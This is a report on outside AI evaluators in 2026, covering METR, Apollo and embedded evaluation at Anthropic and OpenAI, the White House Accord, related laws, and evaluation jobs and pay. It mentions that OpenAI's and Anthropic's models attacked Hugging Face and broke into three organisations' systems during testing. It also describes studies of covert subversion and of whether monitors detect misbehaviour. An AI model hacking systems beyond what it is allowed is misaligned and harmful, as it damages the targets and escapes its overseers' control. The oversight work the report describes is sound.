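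Developers can influence even unpaid evaluators such as METR, because they control access to the evidence. In November 2026, METR published an analysis of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, based on internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates. METR could still publish its main finding, that the rate of improvement had roughly doubled in a year.

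An evaluator's agreement with a developer has to settle more than money, as Apollo's project at OpenAI shows. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support them. OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is valuable, but Apollo would find it hard to detect a breach because it cannot see what OpenAI has withheld.

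METR's rule is worth having, but it addresses only one way a developer can influence an evaluator. A paid evaluator with a firm right to publish could be more independent in practice than an unpaid one whose access depends on the developer's goodwill. An unpaid evaluator with a firm right to publish would be better still, and METR's fundraising suggests that at least a few organisations can afford this.

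### The AI Evaluator Forum and other joint work

If every evaluator negotiates alone, a developer can choose the one that asks for the least. Common standards make this harder, and several groups have begun to write them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, announced that METR had helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum. METR has also contributed to two standards for how evaluators work, AEF-1 and STREAM. The forum can help its members insist on similar conditions, but it cannot make a developer accept them, and evaluators outside the forum can still offer easier terms.

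Evaluators were already cooperating in narrower ways. METR and Apollo joined the consortium that the US AI Safety Institute set up to involve outside organisations in its work. METR and RAND shared the Canary grant, with METR covering autonomous behaviour and RAND covering misuse. FAR.AI is developing tests for a consortium that the EU AI Office uses to study manipulation. Dividing the work this way lets a small group specialise instead of hiring an expert for every risk.

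Common terms for evaluations inside developers are less settled. On 30 September 2026 Apollo published its own principles for these evaluations, which call for public reports that address specific claims about a model's safety. METR has published its own approach to working with AI companies and has a separate policy on conflicts of interest. A developer that brings in both organisations still has to negotiate with each.

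## What new demand for outside evaluators arose in 2026?

For several years, outside evaluators usually received a model shortly before its release, tested it and reported what they found. In January 2025 METR argued that this was inadequate for managing risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it. The incidents of the summer of 2026 fit this argument. During testing, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations, so a check just before release would have done little to prevent the harm.

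### From a six-day investigation to the White House Accord

The attack on Hugging Face created an immediate need for outside investigators. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, work on its premises for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. With more people or more time, they could have read more of the evidence themselves.

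Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more lasting role for outside evaluators in an essay on 12 September. He argued that AI companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models, and he committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic explained the idea six days later in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to employees. They can therefore check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which a test of the finished model can't show.

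Sam Altman of OpenAI responded the same day with a similar pledge, promising "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft also welcomed embedded evaluators, but warned against letting a few entities control oversight. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia was less keen on the general call to slow down. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that he thinks each company is responsible for its own products and should not release one it isn't confident in.

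On 29 September Nvidia nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary and the government can't enforce it. It also asks for less than Amodei and Altman had promised, since a company could arguably satisfy it by hiring a firm for a short review, without giving the evaluators desks or accounts on its systems.

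The companies had their own reasons to agree. A Reuters story, published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, said AI companies were presenting outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down. An evaluation team costs much less than a delayed model. OpenAI was also under legal pressure by November, when California sued it. ITPro reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

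### What each evaluator agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI have made quite different agreements with their evaluators. The details below come from the Reuters story, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

| Developer | Evaluator | People | Duration | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | 6 | From October 2026; no end date reported | No veto by Anthropic, which can redact narrow categories |
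| Anthropic | SecureBio | Not reported | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Not reported | Investment planned over five years | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | 6 | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact evidence |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Not reported | Not reported | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
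| OpenAI | METR | Not reported | First phase covers one training run | Not reported |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Not reported | Second study planned for 2027 | Not reported |

METR's six employees at Anthropic have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who studies alignment risks. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged communications or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explained that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic may still share such details after an internal review if a question justifies it. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers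 had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its computer systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow subject and need permission to publish. SecureBio, which is at this level, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. Those at the highest level have similar publication rights and employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* described METR as the only evaluator at the highest level so far.

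Accenture, the consulting company, was the first evaluator Anthropic named, on 18 September. Its AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, around five times UK AISI's annual budget. However, this is expected investment rather than a contract price, and neither company has published how much of it would pay for evaluators. Accenture will also work for other developers, so some of the people it hires may never work at Anthropic.

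When Anthropic announced the partnership, it described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's. A month later, METR had that access, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as early and more limited. Anthropic also wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked.

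OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. The best-documented one is with Apollo. Six Apollo researchers will examine whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. To do this, they can question intermediate versions of a model and read its training data, rewards and some of its recorded reasoning. OpenAI and Apollo must agree in advance which models, periods and questions Apollo will study. UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, reported that Apollo had given no start date.

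Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule makes Apollo less likely to publish a misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that its employees have volunteered.

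METR's work at OpenAI has two parts. In the first, METR searches for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the developer rewards a model for doing tasks well. METR can choose what to look for and how to provoke it, and has access to versions of the model from different points in training, records of the model's behaviour and the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. The second part would test whether OpenAI's monitoring systems can recognise such behaviour, and would follow the three-week exercise that METR and Redwood carried out there earlier in the autumn. OpenAI and METR had not settled the scope of the second part when they announced it.

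Transluce will judge whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are adequate. In 2027 it plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study is closer to an audit of management than to testing, and the people who do it will need to understand how a company makes decisions as well as how to evaluate a model.

Goodfire's researchers will instead use tools for studying the inside of a model to help OpenAI monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought this looked a lot like contract work, and he seems to be right. Helping a company improve its model is useful safety work, but it is not independent evaluation. Mowshowitz also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

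### METR's other team at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's rate of improvement came out on 5 November, three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedded team. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates the review from 12 August to 29 October, so it began a month before Amodei's essay. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that the review was separate from the embedded evaluators' work and began well before it.

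The review and the embedded project almost certainly had different staff too. Clubic reported that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. Since the two overlapped for the second half of October, METR must have had more than six people working on Anthropic then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the review was separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents as well. Only some of these announcements give staff numbers, so a total would be unreliable, but together the projects took up a good part of a small organisation.

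The review shows how much an outside team can learn from internal data. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. The company's August risk report claimed that its models had not reached this point, and Anthropic invited METR to examine the claim. METR found that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. This puts Anthropic very close to its own threshold, if not beyond it. The company was preparing to go public at the time, so it had an obvious commercial interest in how people read the result.

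### Redactions and commercial ties

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that readers would therefore have to trust its judgement more than was ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

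McCandlish's second reason is a good one, since describing effective research methods could help a competitor. But a company with that reason also has a commercial motive to make the same redaction, and readers can't tell which of the two led to a particular redaction. METR's right to object publicly helps, because Anthropic would have to defend a redaction that METR called unjustified. This is only a partial remedy, because METR can't reveal the material that would prove its point.

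Negotiations over publication were difficult. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had initially wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, including a promise not to veto METR's findings.

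The second dispute is about money. On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator should not accept payment that depends on its findings.

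Accenture does not easily meet these conditions. Anthropic pays it directly, which the letter would allow as long as the fee does not depend on the results. The condition about other business is harder to meet, because Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI, and the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's evaluation contract, so it depends on that contract less than a small testing firm would. But a critical report could damage a product that Accenture's consultants are helping clients use.

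Anthropic said that it was paying Accenture because the work was important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. With a pooled fund, an evaluator's income would no longer depend on satisfying one developer. Nobody has yet set up such a fund for embedded evaluation on a scale close to that of the Accenture partnership. METR funds its own work at Anthropic.

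METR refuses fees, but David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR pointed to its funding rule in reply. Both can be right, because many people in AI safety know one another and have worked at the same organisations. Evaluators who understand frontier models and have no such connections would be hard to find, so a better test of METR is whether it publishes findings that Anthropic would dislike. The November review is some evidence that it does, although Anthropic agreed with many of its conclusions.

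### Does OpenAI's scheme keep Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx thought such conversations were important because employees point out what evaluators have missed.

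OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, or ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, emphasised that the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

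The access seems valuable, especially METR's freedom to search a very large training run. But it is not what Altman promised, because employees can normally talk to their colleagues without asking the company to approve each one. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and worried that the company was replacing the stronger promise with the weaker one. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still keep the promise.

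OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers makes the limits on conversation more important, because two of them linked the dismissals to contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information. The dispute could make other employees cautious even with evaluators whom OpenAI has approved. A formal list of employees approved to talk to evaluators might help a little, since those on it would know they have permission, but it would not help an employee who has noticed a problem and is not on the list.

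### Can six people examine a whole company?

Security specialists disagreed about how much METR's team at Anthropic could achieve. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, called the arrangement exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs was much more doubtful in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He added that six people with employee-level access would receive as many documents as employees do and would spend most of their time trying to keep up.

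Krell's point about volume is convincing, and the investigators at OpenAI had already run into the same problem in the summer. A team of six can still reach conclusions about a few claims if it examines them thoroughly, as Apollo plans to do, but its silence on everything else would not mean that the rest was safe.

If each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord took in a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, they would need 36 people in total. According to Business Standard, METR's entire staff in the summer of 2026 was about 35, including operations and policy employees.

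This is a simple calculation, not a forecast. Nvidia mainly makes chips and might need a smaller or different kind of team. OpenAI, however, has already signed agreements with four organisations, and Anthropic has at least three. The calculation also leaves out developers that did not sign, and the extra people evaluators would need to rotate staff before they grew too close to their hosts.

### Which laws will keep the work going?

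Anthropic and OpenAI made these agreements voluntarily and could decline to renew them once public attention moves on. Organisations deciding whether to hire permanent staff therefore have reason to care more about laws that require evaluations or audits.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement in August 2026. Developers can have their own employees run the tests, so the Act creates work inside companies at least as much as outside them.

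The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is more useful to outside evaluators. Companies that sign it agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. The code makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a company that searched early enough but can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is understandable, since a law can't create experts, but it weakens the duty when evaluators are scarce.

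Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt mainly with auditors, and neither originally required developers to order an audit. SB 813 originally proposed that the state recognise private organisations that could certify AI developers, with certified developers receiving some protection in lawsuits. It would create demand only if developers valued that protection enough to seek certification. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given people a way to report misconduct by them. It would regulate audits that other laws require, which could make them more trustworthy but might also make it slower for a small nonprofit to start doing them.

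Illinois's SB 315 creates the clearest recurring demand because it requires annual audits from 2028. Evaluators can hire permanent staff for work that returns every year, which is difficult when their only contract is a four-month pilot. Auditors would have to recruit before the first audits are due, so the law is likely to affect hiring in 2027. The work may suit large firms such as Accenture better than METR, since annual compliance audits need many people who can reliably follow a fixed procedure, as well as a few who can find unanticipated dangers.

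## What do evaluation jobs require and pay, and do they form a job family?

A job family is a set of related jobs at different levels, held by many people who can move between employers without learning a new trade. In families such as nursing and accountancy, employers use recurring titles, ask for similar skills, recognise levels of seniority and pay comparable amounts. Newcomers follow a known training route, and common standards govern the work. Evaluation and red-teaming had almost none of these features at the start of 2023.

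### Titles

The most common job titles today are research engineer and research scientist, with a team name added. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, covered both roles. Scientists there choose the research questions, design the experiments and are responsible for the conclusions. Engineers write the code needed to run the experiments at scale, and the institute lets people alternate between the two roles. Anthropic also uses both titles, in *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*. METR uses "member of technical staff", and in March 2026 it merged its vacancies for research engineers, research scientists and research leads into one with that title (METR, 2026).

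OpenAI's job titles are more varied. They include *Researcher, Loss of Control* (2026) and *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, who works out how severe harm could happen and checks that the company's tests cover it. The advert for *Data Scientist, Preparedness* has the same team description as the researchers' adverts, but the job is in the data science department. At CAISI, the research scientist who would design evaluations was officially an IT specialist.

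Only a few job titles, such as Apollo's evaluation engineer, name the work itself, so job seekers have to know which teams do the testing. Team names also differ between employers. "Red team" means roughly the same thing at Anthropic and UK AISI, but "Preparedness" is OpenAI's own term.

### How the work has changed

In 2022 and early 2023, much of the work was thinking up prompts, which the first permanent teams then turned into automated question sets. METR was already building tasks for agents, but its job adverts from the first half of 2024 still focused on making test material. It wanted research engineers to produce tasks and benchmarks and to find out how elicitation changed the results. It valued experience of collecting and cleaning text with many human workers, and suggested that having designed coursework might help. The job could "potentially" include running evaluations for governments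 or developers.

By August 2026, running evaluations had become a job in itself. The first duty in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* is to run models on tasks and check the results carefully. The recruit connects each new model to METR's agent software, spots bugs in the transcripts, keeps several evaluations on schedule and writes up the findings for developers' safety reports, regulators and social media. METR wants to run many more evaluations than it has before. It acknowledged that it does not yet run them at the scale, reliability and speed needed for a formal role in regulation.

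OpenAI reused its own wording in two adverts, *Research Engineer, Preparedness*, posted in August 2024, and *Researcher, Preparedness*, posted in January 2026. Both list the same four duties, beginning with identifying new risks and building evaluations for them. The later advert also makes the recruit responsible for the "scientific validity" of the tests. The recruit has to maintain old evaluations so that they don't go out of date or break unnoticed, write the scoring rules, advise on thresholds, and produce records that others can audit and that executives can trust during a launch.

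The tests have become longer and more like real operations. In May 2025 Anthropic was recruiting engineers to create evaluation systems for catastrophic risks, as its Responsible Scaling Policy required. In 2026 it advertised for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* to build autonomous agents that behave like dangerous adversaries, build other agents to stop them, and set the two against each other in simulated attacks. Some of the work connects Claude to robots.

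Propensity testing is newer as a job than capability testing. In March 2026 METR advertised for a researcher to develop "the science of propensity evaluations", which includes judging whether a model capable of causing a catastrophe would be likely to do so in actual use. METR also planned its first large publication on monitorability, meaning how easily an overseer can detect what a model is doing. One reason for the change is that capability tests become less useful as models improve. In 2024 METR sought researchers to find out whether a continuous scale of task difficulty was possible. Its chart of task lengths later provided something like one, but by August 2026 the chart was close to its limit and METR was working on a replacement.

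The incidents of summer 2026 created a specialty, investigating AI incidents, that the 2024 adverts did not mention. METR advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* in late August. The recruit will spend up to several weeks at a time at an AI developer, probably with one to four colleagues, reconstructing what AI agents did. An incident can involve tens of thousands of actions, too many to read by hand, so the investigator also builds AI tools to sort them. METR would like candidates who have worked on formal safety investigations, such as those that follow plane crashes. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* asks for people who can "mine incidents" and turn real failures into repeatable tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* offered no particular job, but sought people with ideas about forensics for AI systems more than a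 year away.

Larger programmes also need managers, though a team of two or three testers would have little use for one. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advert (deadline 30 August 2026) described making research programmes rigorous and fast as "its own discipline". The manager turns vague suggestions into plans with milestones, works out which tasks depend on others, deals with other government departments, and recommends stopping work that isn't succeeding. Candidates need not be machine-learning researchers, but they must understand the experiments well enough to challenge the people running them.

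### Skills and seniority

Most of the technical adverts list the same core skills: strong software engineering, usually in Python, hands-on experience with large language models, the ability to run experiments quickly without close direction, and clear writing. Someone with these skills could plausibly apply to METR, UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Beyond the core, requirements differ even when the subject is the same. Anthropic's cyber red team looks for deep expertise in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* lists a cybersecurity background as "nice to have" and asks instead for experience with deep learning and with safeguards against abuse. The requirements fit the work, since Anthropic's recruit explores what models can do in attack and defence, while OpenAI's mainly builds and tests protections for products. UK AISI's misuse red team wants publications in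 leading machine-learning conferences or journals because its staff invent new methods of attack. METR's forensic investigator must be able to trace an intruder through cloud servers. Few of these people could do each other's jobs, though they could work together on one project.

UK AISI has the clearest career ladder, with junior, senior, staff and principal roles on its misuse red team and five published pay levels, numbered 3 to 7. Anthropic told applicants for its autonomy job that the experience required would depend on an internal job level, which it did not name. METR uses one job title, with a wide pay range, for researchers of very different experience. A person can therefore be promoted within each organisation, but an outsider can't tell which METR salary corresponds to UK AISI's level 6.

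### Pay

The table gives advertised pay, which may differ from what employers offered. Several rows come from copies of the postings on job boards, including those for OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Preparedness* (2025) and Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026).

| Job | Date | Pay per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, research engineer | Online by May 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 | Salary |
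| METR, lead for producing tasks | Online by May 2024 | $209,000–$555,000 | Salary |
| OpenAI, research engineer, Preparedness | May 2025 | $200,000–$370,000 | Unclear in the job-board copy |
| US federal ceiling | 2025 | $250,600 | Salary and bonuses, without special permission, by the America First Policy Institute's account |
| NIST, CAISI research scientist | December 2025 | $120,579–$195,200 | Salary |
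| Rogelberg, OpenAI head of preparedness | December 2025 | $555,000 | Salary; equity is extra |
| OpenAI, researcher, Preparedness | January 2026 | $310,000–$460,000 | Base salary; equity and any bonus are extra |
| OpenAI, researcher, loss of control | March 2026 | $295,000–$445,000 | Base salary; equity and any bonus are extra |
| METR, member of technical staff | March 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 | Base salary; METR has no equity to offer |
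| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team | 2026 | $320,000–$850,000 | Annual salary |
| Anthropic, red team engineer, Safeguards | July 2026 | $320,000 | Salary, from a job-board copy |
| METR, cyberforensics | August 2026 | $402,048–$578,583 | Salary; METR has no equity to offer |
| AI Security Institute, technical roles | September 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 for most offers | Base salary and technical allowance; employer's pension contribution is extra |
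| OpenAI, researcher, cybersecurity risks | November 2026 | $380,000–$500,000 | Base salary; equity and any bonus are extra |

Base salaries at METR and OpenAI overlap almost completely, so METR's claim to compete with the top developers on base pay looks fair when compared with OpenAI. The claim is weaker against Anthropic, whose red team range goes up to $850,000. That is also well above the salary of OpenAI's head of preparedness, although equity might make that job's total pay higher. Between June and November 2026, OpenAI advertised three different safety jobs at the same $380,000 to $500,000, including one on the safety of AI systems that improve themselves. This suggests that OpenAI sets one pay grade for such researchers across the company, rather than setting pay by specialty.

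Government pay is much lower. UK AISI builds each salary from a civil-service base and a technical allowance, which it pays as ordinary salary. At level 7, the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395. The institute's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so at that level it is worth about £21,600, or roughly 15% of the £145,000 salary. Even with the pension contribution, the total is far below the bottom of METR's 2026 range at any recent exchange rate. CAISI's maximum of $195,200 is less than a quarter of Anthropic's.

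Advertised pay has risen. METR's minimum for researchers and engineers went from $180,000 in 2024 to about $285,500 in 2026, while the maximum rose much less in percentage terms, from $420,000 to about $503,000. METR may now be hiring fewer beginners. The 2026 advert also covers more senior jobs, but that would raise the minimum only if METR had dropped the junior ones. OpenAI's minimum for Preparedness work rose from $200,000 in May 2025 to $310,000 in January 2026, though the title also changed from research engineer to researcher. METR's forensic job has a minimum about 40% above its usual one. Experienced incident investigators have many other employers to choose from, and METR was hiring within weeks of the Hugging Face attack.

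### Hiring steps

Employers mostly assess candidates through work tests. In March 2026, METR told applicants for its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* job that it based its decisions mainly on these tests. Its hiring process includes some or all of a coding screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial in its office that usually lasts about two days. METR pays candidates for the tests and the trial, subject to visa rules, and covers travel and accommodation.

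METR's general-interest form, which dates from January 2023 though METR has edited it since, describes a longer process. Candidates took one to three tests, some up to three hours long, and then ideally did a trial of one to four weeks. Few people with jobs could take a month off for a trial, so the two-day version should let more of them apply, but it gives METR much less evidence about each candidate.

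Technical applicants to the UK AI Security Institute submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews, including one with the leadership, according to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Candidates for programme manager complete a take-home planning exercise and discuss it with a current programme manager. Successful candidates also need security checks. The programme manager needs a clearance for which applicants should normally have lived in Britain for five years, though the institute's general guidance mentions two or more years for the same clearance.

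Eligibility for evaluation jobs can depend on nationality or immigration status as well as skill. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, but its non-technical staff must meet civil-service nationality rules. CAISI accepted only US citizens for its research post. OpenAI restricted its Preparedness researchers to US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status, because the work may involve technology under export control. METR has an advantage in hiring foreign staff because, as a nonprofit, it can apply for skilled-worker visas without entering the annual lottery.

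### Salaried evaluators and contractors

The salaries above are for employees, but many people who contribute to evaluations are contractors. Some write tasks, and others attempt them to set human baselines. They are paid for a few hours or for a finished piece of work. Salaried evaluators decide what to test, check what the contractors produce and are responsible for the conclusions.

METR's adverts show how closely the two groups depend on each other. For its 2024 role leading task production, METR preferred candidates who had managed many contributors with little knowledge of the project and had overseen experts in fields the candidates had only just learned. METR had also published a standard format for tasks. In April 2025 it asked researchers to validate evaluations by analysing how human baseliners performed. Neither of the 2024 adverts in the table gives an hourly rate for outside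 workers. The $15 to $20 an hour that Anthropic's crowdworkers earned earlier is a poor guide to pay for tasks that take a skilled engineer a day.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* sets rules to make evaluations written by many people reliable. Authors must supply a log proving that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one example of the task, because failure at an impossible task would otherwise look like proof that a model lacked an ability. They must also run the whole evaluation on a frontier model, read the logs for faults that might make it underperform, and write tests for any scoring program they add.

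Contract work is a weak basis for a career, since a contractor may spend a few days on a task and never learn what the score meant. But it can be a useful way to try out for a job, and METR has treated it as one.

### Training routes

On its task-bounty page in April 2025, METR invited outsiders to use the bounty to see whether they liked the work, and said it might consider those who did especially well for full-time jobs. Someone without a contact in the field could therefore show their ability by writing a good task. METR had also promoted research assistants to full-time researchers in 2023. METR is a small organisation, and these routes into it did not amount to a training system.

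None of the adverts requires a qualification in AI evaluation. Anthropic asks its red team applicants for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and UK AISI's red team looks for publications and research experience. Most recruits must therefore have trained in something else, such as machine learning, security or biology, and learn evaluation at work. OpenAI's advert for an agent safety job explicitly welcomed people who had only recently come to think safety was important.

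This policy brings in capable people quickly and suits a field whose methods change every year. A fixed course designed in 2023 would have taught question sets, but evaluators now need to know how to reconstruct a cyberattack. However, the policy leaves newcomers to compete with experienced engineers for jobs that start at nearly $300,000, and nobody is responsible for training them. UK AISI's level 3, which starts at £65,000, is the closest to a junior grade in the table.

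### Reporting standards

The most specific standard covers reports rather than people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist of what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological evaluations. Three lead authors started from an earlier checklist, added failings they had noticed in recent reports, and revised the result with advice from specialists in transparency, test design and weapons risk. Readers give a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. *STREAM* lets outsiders compare reports from different companies, but a high score shows only that a company described its test well, and the test itself may still be weak.

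*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the *STREAM* checklist to three reports from spring 2025, which predate the checklist, partly to learn which recommendations developers would find hard to follow. METR has contributed to two standards, *STREAM* and AEF-1. Neither has the force of a professional rule, since evaluators can ignore them without losing the right to practise.

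Developers and governments have also published guidance for evaluators. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes how its members arrange outside assessments. The account is useful but not impartial, because these firms decide when such an assessment is appropriate. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), meant for third-party evaluators, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union.

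The government institutes have also begun to discuss the difficult choices evaluators face. AISI summarised an argument by Canada's institute that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as weapons datasets and details of successful attacks. France's institute advised evaluators with limited time and computing power to first work out which findings would matter to a decision. Both recommendations are sensible, but evaluators could follow them in very different ways.

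A formal technical standard is further off. In its *Outline*, a 2025 proposal for a standard on AI testing, NIST put specific methods in an appendix, partly because some were immature, and asked reviewers whether whole sections were missing.

### Is it a job family?

Evaluation jobs meet the test of shared skills. They also meet the test of shared titles fairly well, since employers repeatedly use "research engineer" and "research scientist", although those titles are common throughout AI. Organisations have their own levels of seniority, but employers share no common scale. Base salaries are comparable among METR and the American developers, but not between them and governments. Some kinds of evaluation have voluntary reporting standards, but there is no training route for the work.

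The best practical evidence that a job family is forming is probably that people move between employers. Mikita Balesni went from Apollo to OpenAI, and OpenAI hired its head of preparedness from Anthropic. But these are experienced specialists whom other employers already knew. For most applicants, evaluation is still a branch of machine-learning engineering or security research that they enter from other work, and the forensic and programme-management jobs of 2026 have made evaluation jobs more varied than they were in 2024.

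## How many evaluators are there, and is there a shortage?

Estimating how many people hold these jobs means combining figures published by employers, surveys of the wider AI safety field, job-board vacancies, and the contributor lists in papers and model reports. Each source misses some evaluators and includes people who do other work.

### What the available counts include

The most detailed survey of the field dates from September 2025. According to EA Crux Project's wiki *Safety Research & Resources*, it found about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) in technical AI safety research at 68 organisations, and about 500 in governance and policy. The survey's author used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff each had. The same author had estimated 400 for both groups together in 2022.

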